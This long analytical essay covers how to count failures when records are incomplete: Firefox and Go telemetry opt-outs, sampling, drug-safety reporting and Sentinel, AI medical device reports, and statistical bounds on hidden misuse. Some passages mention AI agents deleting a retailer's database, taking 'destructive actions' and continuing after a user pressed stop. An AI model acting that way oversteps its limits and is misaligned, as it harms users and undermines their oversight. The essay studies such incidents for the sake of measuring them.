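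Mozilla has tried for years to find out how many Firefox users send no telemetry. Its planning page *Improve Opt-in* said that only about 2% of users took part when telemetry was new and opt-in, and proposed turning it on by default in the earliest test versions. In 2013, a discussion opened by the developer taras.mozilla, *Track telemetry uptake on beta + release once the new FHR UI goes in*, reported that telemetry was on in 88% of Nightly installations and 6.2% of Beta installations. An analyst added that data from people who had opted in should be treated as biased, whatever the rate, unless other information showed otherwise.

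Mozilla turned telemetry on by default for the general public in 2015, but an unknown share of users still sent nothing, partly because some firms installed versions of Firefox with telemetry switched off (Mozilla, 2018). Mozilla believed that the large majority of users did send data but could not measure this, so it planned to have a sample of browsers report whether telemetry was on, without any user identifier. rhelmer's *ship Telemetry Coverage SAO update* describes the add-on that did this for 1% of users.

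Mozilla had to collect some data from people who had refused telemetry in order to count them. *Mozilla is still screwing around with privacy in Firefox* (2018), a critical blog post, objected that the add-on used for the count would send data even from people who had opted out, and that any message it sent would reveal the sender's IP address to the server. Mozilla had provided a separate setting for refusing the measurement, but people who had turned off telemetry could reasonably think they had already refused. Mozilla does not appear to have published the result.

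Since version 136, Firefox has sent a very limited daily message that Mozilla uses to count active users, and this message has its own opt-out, according to Mozilla's *Manage daily usage ping data collection settings in Firefox*. A user can therefore refuse to share technical data and still be counted in the denominator.

The denominator of a crash rate can also leave out most users. Mozilla's dashboard measured hours of use on Linux only for official copies of Firefox, but most Linux users had versions adapted by Ubuntu and other distributors, as an engineer noted in Mozilla's *On linux, content_crash rate seems to be getting worse release over release*. The resulting crash rate therefore described a minority of Linux users.

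### Taking a small random sample of each run

In *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (2003), Liblit, Aiken and colleagues proposed collecting a little information from every run of a program, including runs that ended normally. They added many small checks to the program's code, such as whether a function had returned zero. Each time the program reached a check, it had a small chance, such as 1 in 100, of running it. The choice has to be random. If a loop contained two checks and the program ran every hundredth check it reached, it would run one of them on every fiftieth pass and never run the other.

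At the end of the run, the program reports how often each condition was true, but not in what order. Liblit and colleagues tested this on an encryption program with a known bug, tracking 1,710 conditions across 2,990 runs, 88 of which crashed. Only 45 conditions had ever been true in a crashed run, and only two of those had never been true in a successful run. One of the two pointed directly to the bug. Ordinary crash reports could not have narrowed the list this far, because they contain nothing about successful runs.

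Sampling at a low rate can still find rare events if there are enough runs. Suppose that an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and that the program samples it 1 time in 100. The chance that any one run both contains the event and reports it is 1 in 100,000. The chance that n runs all fail to report it is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of seeing the event at least once, this has to fall to 10%:

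$$n = \frac{\log(0.10)}{\log(1 - 1/100{,}000)} \approx 230{,}258$$

Liblit and colleagues reach the same number of runs for an event that occurs in 1 of 100 runs and is sampled 1 time in 1,000. They calculated that Microsoft would have that many runs every 19 minutes if each of the 60 million people with an Office XP licence opened Word twice a week.

Measuring how often the event occurs takes far more data than seeing it once. An estimate that is usually within 20% of the true frequency needs about 100 sightings, or 10 million runs.

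The calculation also assumes that every run has a chance of being sampled. If a fifth of runs never report but are otherwise typical, the total number of runs needed rises from about 230,000 to 288,000. If the event happens only in runs that never report, no number of runs is enough to observe it. Random sampling reduces how much each participant reveals, but it doesn't correct the bias caused by people opting out.

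### The argument over Go

In February 2023, Russ Cox, a Google engineer who led work on the programming language Go, proposed adding telemetry to the tools programmers use to build Go software. He wanted a form of data collection that suited open-source projects (Cox, 2023, *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects*). He had long believed that tests and surveys were enough to guide Go's development, but had since collected many examples of decisions they could not settle.

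*The Design of Transparent Telemetry* proposes that Go's tools keep simple counts in weekly files on the user's computer. A public review would decide which counts to collect, and Go's website would publish the results. Each week, a random draw on each computer would determine whether it sent a report, with a probability no higher than the statistics required.

Part of Cox's case for turning telemetry on by default was that each installation could then report less often. Estimating the share of installations that use a feature to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, takes about 16,600 random reports, however many installations there are. For a weekly estimate, each of a million installations would send a report about once every 60 weeks. If only 50,000 people volunteered, each would have to report about every three weeks.

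The first person to reply to the announcement on the Go developers' mailing list, quoted in *Go and telemetry*, liked most of the approach but called opt-out "a non-starter". In the official discussion, *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, one participant argued that leaving telemetry off until users gave informed consent might be worthwhile even if it cut the value of the data to a tenth. Others suggested a reminder for people who had not yet chosen, or consent that expired on a set date. *Google's Go may add telemetry that's on by default* reported that some developers did not trust Google. The Go team initially objected that too few people would opt in for the data to be useful.

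Low-rate sampling was a good answer to concerns about how much data would leave a user's computer, but it did not address the objection from many of the critics that users would not be asked first.

Sixteen days after the proposal, Cox responded to the feedback in *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* by making the design opt-in. The rest of the design stayed largely the same, including the public review of what to collect. But the random sample now comes only from volunteers, so a margin of error of one percentage point applies to volunteers, not to Go users in general. This may be acceptable for fixing bugs, because a bug that volunteers encounter is a real bug. It would be a much more serious problem for estimating misuse, since people who misuse a product have a reason not to volunteer.

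### Why AI failures are harder to count

Windows can detect a crash without information about what the user was doing, but most AI failures don't trigger an error. A chatbot that gives wrong tax advice finishes its reply normally, and a coding agent that deletes the wrong database has run a valid command. A few AI failures can be detected automatically. An agent's software could count how often a permission check blocked an action, or how often the agent kept working after the user pressed stop, without sending any of the conversation. These counts would help in the case of the retailer's deleted database only if the retailer had set a permission that the software could check, rather than just putting an instruction in the prompt.

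Crash labels also work for bugs that nobody has anticipated. A new bug usually causes a crash at a new position in the code and so creates its own bucket. But AI classifiers mostly sort conversations into predefined categories, so they may score a new kind of misuse as harmless. A person or another model has to examine the content to discover the new category.

Poor grouping makes it hard to estimate how many problems remain undiscovered. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses the bugs that testers have met only once to estimate the share of users who will still meet an unknown bug. The method requires automatic records, because otherwise the number of reports partly reflects who bothers to report. It also requires engineers to recognise when two reports describe the same bug. In the Office trial, 6% of PowerPoint's reports were alone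 in their buckets, and Glerum and colleagues assumed these were grouping errors, since in their experience real bugs always recur. With AI failures, two conversations about the same underlying problem may not share a single sentence.

People rarely have a reason to hide a crash, but someone running a phishing operation has a strong reason to turn reporting off. Microsoft found attacks through crash reports, including some that exploited previously unknown security flaws. But those reports presumably came mostly from the victims' computers, where the attack had made a program fail, while an AI provider's records usually come from the attacker's side.

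Asking for more detail only when it is needed works well if the failure happens again. Thousands of people might receive the same wrong tax advice, so a provider could ask the next few for permission to read their conversations. The provider would not get that second chance with a single attacker. Microsoft had a similar problem with Windows XP, because engineers might request a fuller memory dump from a computer that never crashed in the same way again. Windows Vista saved the full dump on the user's computer first and sent it only on request. A firm could likewise keep its AI agents' transcripts and share one after an accident, but an attacker who held the only copy would delete it.

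### Practices that carry over

AI providers can measure usage even where they cannot record what people said, as they already do for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Breaking usage down by privacy setting and product type would show how much of it each failure rate leaves out. Firefox's experience suggests asking separately for consent to measure usage, and checking that the failures and the hours of use come from the same group of users.

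Random sampling is also useful if the sample contains enough context. According to Mozilla's *Crash Ping Lifecycle*, Firefox processes every crash notice from its test versions but only a random sample from the public release, about 5,000 for each combination of operating system and process type. This prevents the most common systems from dominating the sample. An AI provider could similarly draw a fixed number of tasks from each type of customer that permits it.

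It would do better to sample whole tasks than single requests. Suppose an attack consists of 200 harmless-looking requests. A 1% sample of requests would include two of them on average, which is probably too few for anyone to recognise the attack. A 1% sample of tasks would miss 99 such attacks in 100 but contain the hundredth in full. That is enough to estimate how common the attacks are if there are many of them, though it is no way to stop them. (Random audits of use that is normally hidden raise further questions of consent.)

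Collecting little by default should make people more willing to take part. For most purposes a provider needs only the type of failure and a count, so it can request the text only when those are not enough. This approach works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse, where the text is often the only evidence.

Publishing telemetry data lets outsiders check what a company collects and draw their own conclusions. *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026) reports that Firefox collects telemetry from about 200 million monthly users and that anyone can query the low-resolution totals. An AI provider could publish the types of incident it counts, its sampling rates and the share of use it cannot examine. It would have good reason to keep the exact rules of its misuse classifiers private, because attackers could use them to avoid detection.

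## What drug-safety reporting teaches

When a drug damages someone's liver, the harm isn't recorded automatically, so somebody has to notice it, suspect the drug and tell a regulator. Many AI failures come to light in much the same way. Drug regulators have depended on such reports for decades (Canada's system dates from 1965), and researchers have measured how much harm goes unreported.

### How a side effect reaches a regulator

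Clinical trials often miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear, so regulators continue collecting evidence after they approve a drug. Much of this evidence comes from spontaneous reporting. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects a side effect can tell the regulator or the manufacturer, which passes the report on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU each keep a large database of these reports, and the World Health Organization (WHO) keeps the largest.

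In Canada, manufacturers and hospitals must report serious drug reactions, and anyone else may report them voluntarily. According to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*, 93.6% of the reports in 2019 came from those with a legal duty to report. Volunteers probably matter more than that figure suggests, because a manufacturer usually learns of a reaction only when a doctor or patient mentions it.

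People don't file reports when a drug causes no trouble, so a regulator may have 500 reports of a reaction without knowing whether 10,000 or 10 million people took the drug. Prescription records help only partly. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* divided reports by the number of people with an outpatient prescription, which left out patients treated only in hospital and people who bought medicines over the counter. A prescription also doesn't show that the patient took the drug.

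### How many side effects go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies had looked intensively for side effects in groups of patients, so the reviewers could work out what share never reached the official reporting system. The median unreported share was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

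If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases. At 82%, it represents between five and six, and at 98%, it represents 50. So no standard multiplier can convert the number of reports into the number of cases.

In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

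Newer figures vary just as widely. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* examined the records of 500 patients admitted to a heart and lung hospital in Quebec between 2018 and 2021. The patients had 302 serious adverse events, and the hospital reported none of them to Health Canada, the national regulator, even after a law made such reports compulsory in 2019. The study counted any serious medical event in a patient on medication, so the drugs may not have caused all 302, but that is unlikely to explain why the hospital reported none.

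*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Doctors had reported only 4% of 674 cases. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Both conditions are hard to overlook, so the difference probably has more to do with the reporting habits of the people treating the patients.

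Legal duties and education campaigns seem to have limited effect on those habits. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation* describes an alternative from British Columbia, where developers built reporting into the software that clinicians use to warn one another about a patient's drug reactions. The system can automatically report serious reactions to Health Canada. Something similar could work for AI agents. The engineers who restored the retailer's deleted database would be more likely to report the incident if their backup tool drafted the report.

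### Why reports can rise when harm does not

In October 2010, the FDA approved dabigatran, a blood thinner that lowers the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. The usual treatment, warfarin, had been on the market for over 50 years. Both drugs can cause fatal bleeding, and in a trial of 18,000 patients, major bleeding was about equally common with each. But in the months after approval, the FDA received bleeding reports at a higher rate for dabigatran than for warfarin (Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013, *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*).

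The FDA's *Safety review of post-market reports of serious bleeding events* (2011) suggests that few people report bleeding caused by warfarin because the risk is well known. It also lists a drug's time on the market, label wording and publicity as influences on reporting.

Analysts can't correct for changes in reporting over time by assuming that every drug follows what pharmacologists call the "Weber effect", in which reports about a new drug peak within about two years of approval and then decline. *Diverging Safety Signals* found this pattern for only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy. *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS* (2014) summarizes an analysis of 62 drugs in the FDA's database that found little sign of it.

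Publicity about one product can also affect reports about its competitors. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug. After it was withdrawn, reports of muscle breakdown increased for other drugs of the same type.

Changes in the law have similar effects. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* found that German reports about drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder rose between 2017 and 2018, probably because companies now had to forward non-serious reports to the EU's database. In this and earlier studies by the same group, most of the increase came from consumers' reports and from reactions classed as non-serious, which fits with the drugs being no more dangerous than before. Any new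 duty to report AI incidents is likely to produce a similar jump, and analysts could check whether it reflects more harm by looking at the most severe incidents separately.

### Comparing shares of reports

Since regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, they compare the reports with one another. Disproportionality analysis takes the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular harm and divides it by the same share among the reports on all other drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues set out the main versions of the method. The simplest, the proportional reporting ratio, is

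$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here a is the number of reports of the harm for the product of interest, b is the number of other reports for that product, and c and d are the corresponding numbers for all other products.

Suppose a public body collects reports on AI models, and one model has these totals:

| | Destructive agent actions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 40 | 360 | 400 |
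| All other models | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

Destructive actions make up 10% of the model's reports and 2% of other models' reports, a ratio of 5. Under a common drug-safety rule, reviewers look more closely when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-square statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how surprising the difference would be if only chance were at work, and here it is about 91.

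Now suppose that many of the model's customers switch to zero data retention (ZDR), and 200 of its 360 other reports disappear. This could easily happen if those reports came from the provider's review of stored conversations, while reports of deleted databases came from customer complaints. Destructive actions are now 40 of 200 reports, or 20%, and the ratio rises to 10, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. The ratio would also rise to 10 if the developer had fixed the faults behind those 200 reports, and the model would look worse despite having improved.

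Privacy settings could also hide reports of the destructive actions. If 30 of those 40 reports disappeared and all 360 others remained, the ratio would fall to 1.35, too low to prompt an investigation.

Some under-reporting does no damage. If half of all the model's reports went missing, whatever their subject, 20 of the remaining 200 would concern destructive actions and the ratio would still be 5. A close relative of the ratio, the reporting odds ratio (ROR), shows when this cancelling works. It equals ad/bc, or 5.4 in the original table. If r stands for the share of failures in each cell that somebody reports, then

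$$\text{observed ROR} = \text{true ROR} \times \frac{r_a \, r_d}{r_b \, r_c}$$

The last fraction equals 1 if, for example, the model's customers report every kind of failure half as often as other people do, and everyone reports deletions three times as often as wrong answers. These differences are large, but they cancel. The fraction moves away from 1 when one model's customers report one kind of failure unusually often or rarely compared with their other failures. In the ZDR example, the share of other failures reported falls to 160/360 of its former level and nothing else changes, so the odds ratio rises by a factor of 2.25, to 12.25.

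A problem with one product can also mask the same problem in another. If a news story led users of the other models to file 400 more reports of destructive actions, such reports would make up 500 of 5,400 reports, or 9.3%. The first model's ratio would drop from 5 to 1.1, even though its own reports had not changed.

For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues treat the method as a first screening step that cannot measure risk, and they advise against using it to compare the safety of different drugs. When the ratio is high, someone has to read the individual reports and judge whether the drug is a plausible cause. The FDA withholds the written accounts from its public database to protect patients, so outside researchers may have to file a freedom of information request to read them. If an AI incident happens under ZDR, the provider may have no transcript that researchers could request.

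### Weight-loss drugs and suicide

A recent scare shows how much the screening step can depend on the database and the comparison. Semaglutide and liraglutide treat diabetes and obesity by imitating a gut hormone, GLP-1. Iceland's regulator received reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in people taking them, and in July 2023 the FDA began investigating.

- In the WHO's database, *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found unusually many reports of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide. The excess was no longer detectable when the analysis left out people who also took antidepressants.
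- In the FDA's database, *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found no excess for semaglutide. It found a ratio of 18 for completed suicide with liraglutide, based on very few cases.
- In the EU's database, Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, calculated a ratio of 2.7 for semaglutide relative to tirzepatide, a newer drug of a similar type.

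Scavone and colleagues also had to discard 31,243 of their 76,847 reports because the reports did not record why the patient was taking the drug. None of these studies could measure how many people had taken the drugs, and more reports would not have solved that problem.

### How Sentinel answered the question

The FDA turned to Sentinel, its active surveillance system, which draws on the records of American health insurers and healthcare organisations. The records of about 138.7 million people are still growing, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. They cover diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, so they include patients who took a drug and had no trouble.

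Each participating organisation keeps its own records, so the FDA does not hold this data centrally. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, each organisation first converts its records into a common format and removes or masks details that directly identify patients. To answer a question, each organisation runs the same analysis program on its own machines and returns only de-identified results to a coordinating centre. Without the common format, a program written for one insurer's database would fail on another's. The centre also checks each new batch of data for gaps, contradictions and unexplained changes since the last batch.

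The FDA compared about 1.16 million new users of GLP-1 drugs with 1.08 million new users of another type of diabetes drug, using records from ten organisations. Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years with GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 with the alternative. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk with GLP-1 drugs was 0.93 times the risk with the alternative (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08), so a large increase is unlikely.

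The study had two limitations that are hard to fix with insurance records. It covered people with diabetes, while the suicide warnings were on drugs for weight loss. It also missed suicidal thoughts that patients never mentioned to a doctor, because these lead to no insurance claim. The FDA therefore also pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, which did cover suicidal thoughts, and again found no increased risk. In January 2026, the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warning from three weight-loss drugs (FDA, 2026).

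### When complete records mislead

Dabigatran was an earlier and less clear test. The FDA used Mini-Sentinel, the system's pilot version, to count patients diagnosed with bleeding. The agency's *Update on the risk for serious bleeding events with the anticoagulant Pradaxa* (2012) reported that bleeding in the stomach or intestines was 1.6 to 2.2 times as frequent among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran. This suggested that the alarming reports about dabigatran had resulted from novelty and publicity.

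But the pilot had not adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients, such as age. A larger study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients, all 65 or older, adjusted for many such differences. Contrary to the pilot, it found that major gastrointestinal bleeding was 28% more frequent with dabigatran, although bleeding in the brain was 66% less frequent (FDA, 2014). Clinical trials also found more gastrointestinal bleeding with dabigatran, and NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel* cites a pooled estimate of a 41% increase.

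The pilot had data on both how many patients bled and how many took each drug, but it still got the direction of the difference between the drugs wrong for one of the two harms, at least for older patients. A provider with records of every conversation could make the same mistake. If experienced engineers mostly use one coding agent and beginners mostly another, the difference between the agents' failure rates may be due more to the users than to the agents.

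### Reports on AI-enabled medical devices

Medical safety reporting already covers AI devices such as software that reads scans. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI devices to the FDA's device database and found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Two types of product, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of those reports.

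The report counts don't show that these two are the most dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Location matters more for AI than for most devices, because a model may work well in the hospital where its developers tested it and badly in another.

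Classification errors are also common. Both deaths in the data were of users of the glucose monitor, but neither report attributed the death to the device. In another case, software for analysing heart scans had apparently missed a problem, but the manufacturer investigated and traced the error to a human analyst.

Some failures would not appear in the database even if everybody reported perfectly. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. No single patient's case can show that the device is wrong, because someone with an 80% chance may still be healthy, so nobody has an event to report. Someone can detect the fault only by comparing predictions with outcomes across the whole group. General-purpose chatbots have the same problem if, say, they are slightly too confident in thousands of answers.

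In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries to test how well such records identify devices that are later recalled. They found no entry in either source for 826 devices, but manufacturers had recalled 22 of these, just over half of the 43 recalls in the study. Manufacturers had also recalled eight of the 16 devices with entries in both sources. The higher recall rate in this group may be partly circular, because manufacturers use safety notices to announce corrective actions.

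Some of the missing entries may exist under another name. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that the standard naming systems for devices have no codes for AI, so the researchers had to screen many records by hand. A public AI incident database could avoid this by requiring the name and version of the model in every report.

### How far the methods carry over to AI

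Unlike drug companies, AI providers can count how much people use their products, at least on their own servers. But regulators and outside researchers rarely get those counts broken down by model and type of use. Until providers publish them, a public body would have to compare shares of reports, despite that method's weaknesses.

Sentinel also depends on the standard codes that hospitals and insurers use to record diagnoses for billing. Companies have no comparable reason to record an agent's mistakes in standard codes, and one firm may log a deleted database as an outage while another logs it as human error. Even medical codes can be unreliable. The FDA cautioned in 2012 that it had not checked the bleeding diagnoses against patients' full records.

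AI products also change much faster than drugs. A pill usually has the same active ingredient while it is on sale, so reports from different years are about the same drug. The FDA took two and a half years to resolve the concern about GLP-1 drugs, and in that time an AI provider would probably have replaced its model several times. Even regulated AI changes often. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. If reports don't include the model version, a fault that the developer fixed in March will still count against the model in September.

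The method for comparing reports only works if we know which product caused the harm. A patient can read the name on the packet, but victims of AI misuse often don't know that AI was involved, let alone which model. Spontaneous reports will therefore reveal little about deliberate misuse, except where victims or investigators can trace it.

Incident reports should work better for accidents, especially striking ones with an obvious cause. Cutroneo and colleagues consider spontaneous reports well suited to rare conditions that drugs often cause, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, and poorly suited to heart attacks and cancer, which are common even without the drug. An AI agent wiping a disk is like the skin reaction, since the command in its log shows the cause. A decline in a student's writing after a year of using a chatbot is more like a heart attack, because many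 students' writing declines for other reasons. To detect that harm, researchers would need to follow a defined group of users over time and compare them with similar non-users.

A version of Sentinel for AI agents could leave the records with the firms that use the agents, provided they keep logs. A coordinating body would send every firm the same program, and each firm would return only the resulting counts. For each model version, the program might count the total number of tasks and the number in which an agent deleted data and someone restored a backup within a day. It could also count deletions by human engineers for comparison.

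An AI version of the FDA's pilot would require firms to agree on a common log format, and it would not end selection bias. The FDA acknowledged that the patients in its pilot did not necessarily represent the US population. Firms that volunteered for the AI version would probably keep better logs than other firms and perhaps supervise their agents more closely, so their failure rate could be lower.

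## Estimating failures that were never recorded

A provider with incomplete records can try to estimate what it has missed. In the million-account example, it sees 800 cases of misuse in 800,000 visible accounts, a rate of 0.1%, but misses the 600 cases in the 200,000 hidden accounts, which bring the true rate to 0.14%. Statisticians have several ways to estimate the true rate, most of which use an assumption in place of the missing records.

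### Weighting the visible accounts

The most common correction, inverse probability weighting, counts each visible account as more than one account to represent hidden accounts of the same type. The weight is 1 divided by the probability that an account of that type is visible. In the example, 40% of developer accounts are visible, so each counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5 accounts. About 93% of chat accounts are visible, so each counts as about 1.07. With these weights, the 380 visible developer cases and 420 visible chat cases add up to 1,400, the same total as applying the case rate among each type's visible accounts to all accounts of that type.

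To account for more traits, such as country and request volume, the provider would estimate those probabilities with a regression. An outside researcher without account-level data could instead adjust the weights until the sample matches published totals, such as the number of accounts in each country and on each plan.

Both versions assume that hidden accounts behave like visible accounts with the same known traits. Suppose hidden developers misuse the model twice as often as visible developers, at 7.6 per 1,000, because some of them hid their records to conceal misuse. The true total is then 1,970 cases, but the weighted estimate is still 1,400, 29% too low. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) notes that survey designers mostly rely on weights, although the assumption behind them is implausible when people can decline to take part.

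Weights also become unreliable when the provider can see few accounts of a type. If it could see only 500 of 50,000 hospital accounts, each visible case would count as 100, and one mistaken flag would add 100 false cases to the estimate.

HIV surveys show how much the choice of method can matter. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* (Palma, Marra and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on surveys of seven African countries, in which 84% of the 142,706 eligible people gave blood. Weighting never moved an estimate by more than 1.3 percentage points. Multiple imputation, which fills in each missing result with predictions from known traits, relies on much the same assumption as weighting but sometimes gave very different estimates. For men in Malawi, weighting gave an HIV prevalence of 8.9% and imputation gave 16.5%. There is also reason to doubt the assumption,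 because people who have HIV and know or suspect it are more likely to decline a test, according to *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation*.

Weighting does not help with cases that are on file but unrecognised. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studied pregnancy in police accounts of car crashes. Officers had little reason to mention a pregnancy after a minor crash, so many pregnant women appear in the data as not pregnant. Giving the recorded pregnancies extra weight produced such a narrow range of results that detection bias seemed hardly to matter, which the study calls backward. Misuse that a classifier missed causes the same problem, because those accounts appear in the provider's data as innocent.

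### Models of who opts out

Selection models, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, allow hidden and visible accounts to differ in ways nobody has measured. They use one equation for whether an account is visible and another for whether it has misuse:

$$\text{visible if } a + bZ + u > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{misuse if } c + e > 0$$

Here u and e stand for all the unmeasured influences on visibility and misuse, respectively, and the model estimates the correlation between them. If that correlation is zero, weighting is enough. Z is a variable that changes whether an account is visible but has no other connection with misuse. Without a Z, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution of u and e.

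In the HIV surveys, Z was the identity of the interviewer. Some interviewers are more persuasive than others, and consent rates ranged from 60% to 100%, but an interviewer's persuasiveness does not affect whether a person has HIV. If more persuasive interviewers find a higher rate of HIV among the people they test, the reluctant people they persuaded probably have a higher rate than those who consent readily. Palma and colleagues found this pattern in three of the seven countries.

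For AI, Z could be a default setting that the provider assigns at random. Suppose half of the million accounts start with record-keeping on and the other half have to choose for themselves.

| Setting at sign-up | Accounts | Visible accounts | Visible cases | Visible cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 1.11 |
| User must choose | 500,000 | 350,000 | 300 | 0.86 |

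Because assignment was random, the two halves should contain about the same number of cases. The default made another 100,000 accounts and 200 cases visible, so people who shared only because of the default have a misuse rate of 2 per 1,000. That is more than double the rate among people who share their records when they have to choose, which is good evidence that the observed rate is too low.

The experiment cannot measure the misuse rate among the 10% of people who hide their records even when the default is on. If their rate matches that of the people the default swayed, the overall rate is 1.2 per 1,000. A standard model that assumes u and e follow a bell curve extends the upward trend and gives about 1.37. That happens to be close to the true rate of 1.4, but the provider could not know that.

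Palma and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data. They tried 19 mathematical forms for the link between refusing a test and having HIV. For men in Tanzania, some forms gave a prevalence of 4% to 5% and others 6% to 8%. The best-fitting form gave 7.9%, about twice the weighted estimate of 3.8%. It implied that roughly a third of the men who refused had HIV, which is possible but hard to believe without other evidence.

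A randomised default would not work as Z if it changed people's behaviour. Users who see a notice that the provider keeps their chats might stop misusing the model or misuse another one instead, and the two halves would no longer contain the same number of cases. The default also has to affect which records the analyst can see. Randomising ChatGPT's training switch could help correct a public dataset such as Signals, but OpenAI's safety team can examine the chats whichever way the switch is set.

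A change of terms is usually a worse candidate. Anthropic's retention rule for Claude Fable 5 changed which records existed, but it arrived with a new model, which some customers declined to use, so any change in measured misuse could have several causes. A better test would introduce new terms to similar customers in random order, on a model they already use, and count how many leave. Even then, nobody could fully verify that the terms affected only visibility. Palma and colleagues call the equivalent assumption about interviewers untestable, since survey managers may have sent their best interviewers to difficult areas. They suggest assigning interviewers at random in future surveys.

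### Reporting a range

The economist Charles Manski starts from what the data show without any assumption about the hidden cases. If h is the hidden share of accounts and v is the visible misuse rate, the true rate is lowest when no hidden account has misuse and highest when every hidden account does:

$$(1-h)\,v \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; (1-h)\,v + h$$

If 20% of accounts are hidden and the failure rate among visible accounts is 0.1%, the true rate lies between 0.08% and 20.08%. The range is always as wide as the hidden share, however many accounts are visible. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful. Manski revived them in 1990 and worked out how to narrow them with assumptions that people might accept.

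Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied the method to Illinois, which had tested about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020. With so few people tested, the worst-case range for the infection rate was more than 99 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari then assumed that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested people, which was reasonable because people generally needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test. This narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%. Most of the remaining width came from uncertainty about the tests' accuracy. About 19.5% of the people tested were positive, and they allowed for up to 40% of the negative results to be wrong.

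The equivalent assumption for AI, that hidden accounts are no riskier than visible ones, would narrow the range to 0.08% to 0.1%. But nobody has a comparable reason to believe it, because providers don't choose which accounts to monitor based on signs of misuse.

A weaker assumption limits how much riskier the hidden accounts could be. If their misuse rate is k times the visible rate, the true rate is

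$$(1-h)\,v + h\,k\,v$$

and the results for different values of k are as follows.

| Hidden rate as a multiple of the visible rate (k) | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% |
| 0.2 | 0.084% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.14% |
| 5 | 0.18% |
| 10 | 0.28% |
| 1,000 (every hidden account has misuse) | 20.08% |

If hidden accounts are at most five times as risky as visible ones, the true rate is between 0.08% and 0.18%. The visible records cannot show whether five is the right limit. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) makes the same point about surveys in which some people don't respond. The observed data depend only on the response rate and the rate among respondents, while the true rate also depends on how respondents and nonrespondents differ.

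Publishing the table exposes the assumption to criticism. A provider that thinks its zero data retention (ZDR) customers are unusually careful can argue for a k of 0.2, a critic worried about stolen keys can argue for 10, and both can read the resulting estimates from the table. The calculation can also be run backwards from a threshold. If a regulator wants to know whether the true rate is below 0.2%, the answer is yes unless hidden accounts are more than six times as risky as visible ones, and people can then debate whether that is plausible. A single weighted estimate of 0.1% is much harder to debate because it relies on an assumption that the method does not state openly, that k equals 1. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, calls reporting exact figures based on weak assumptions "incredible certitude".

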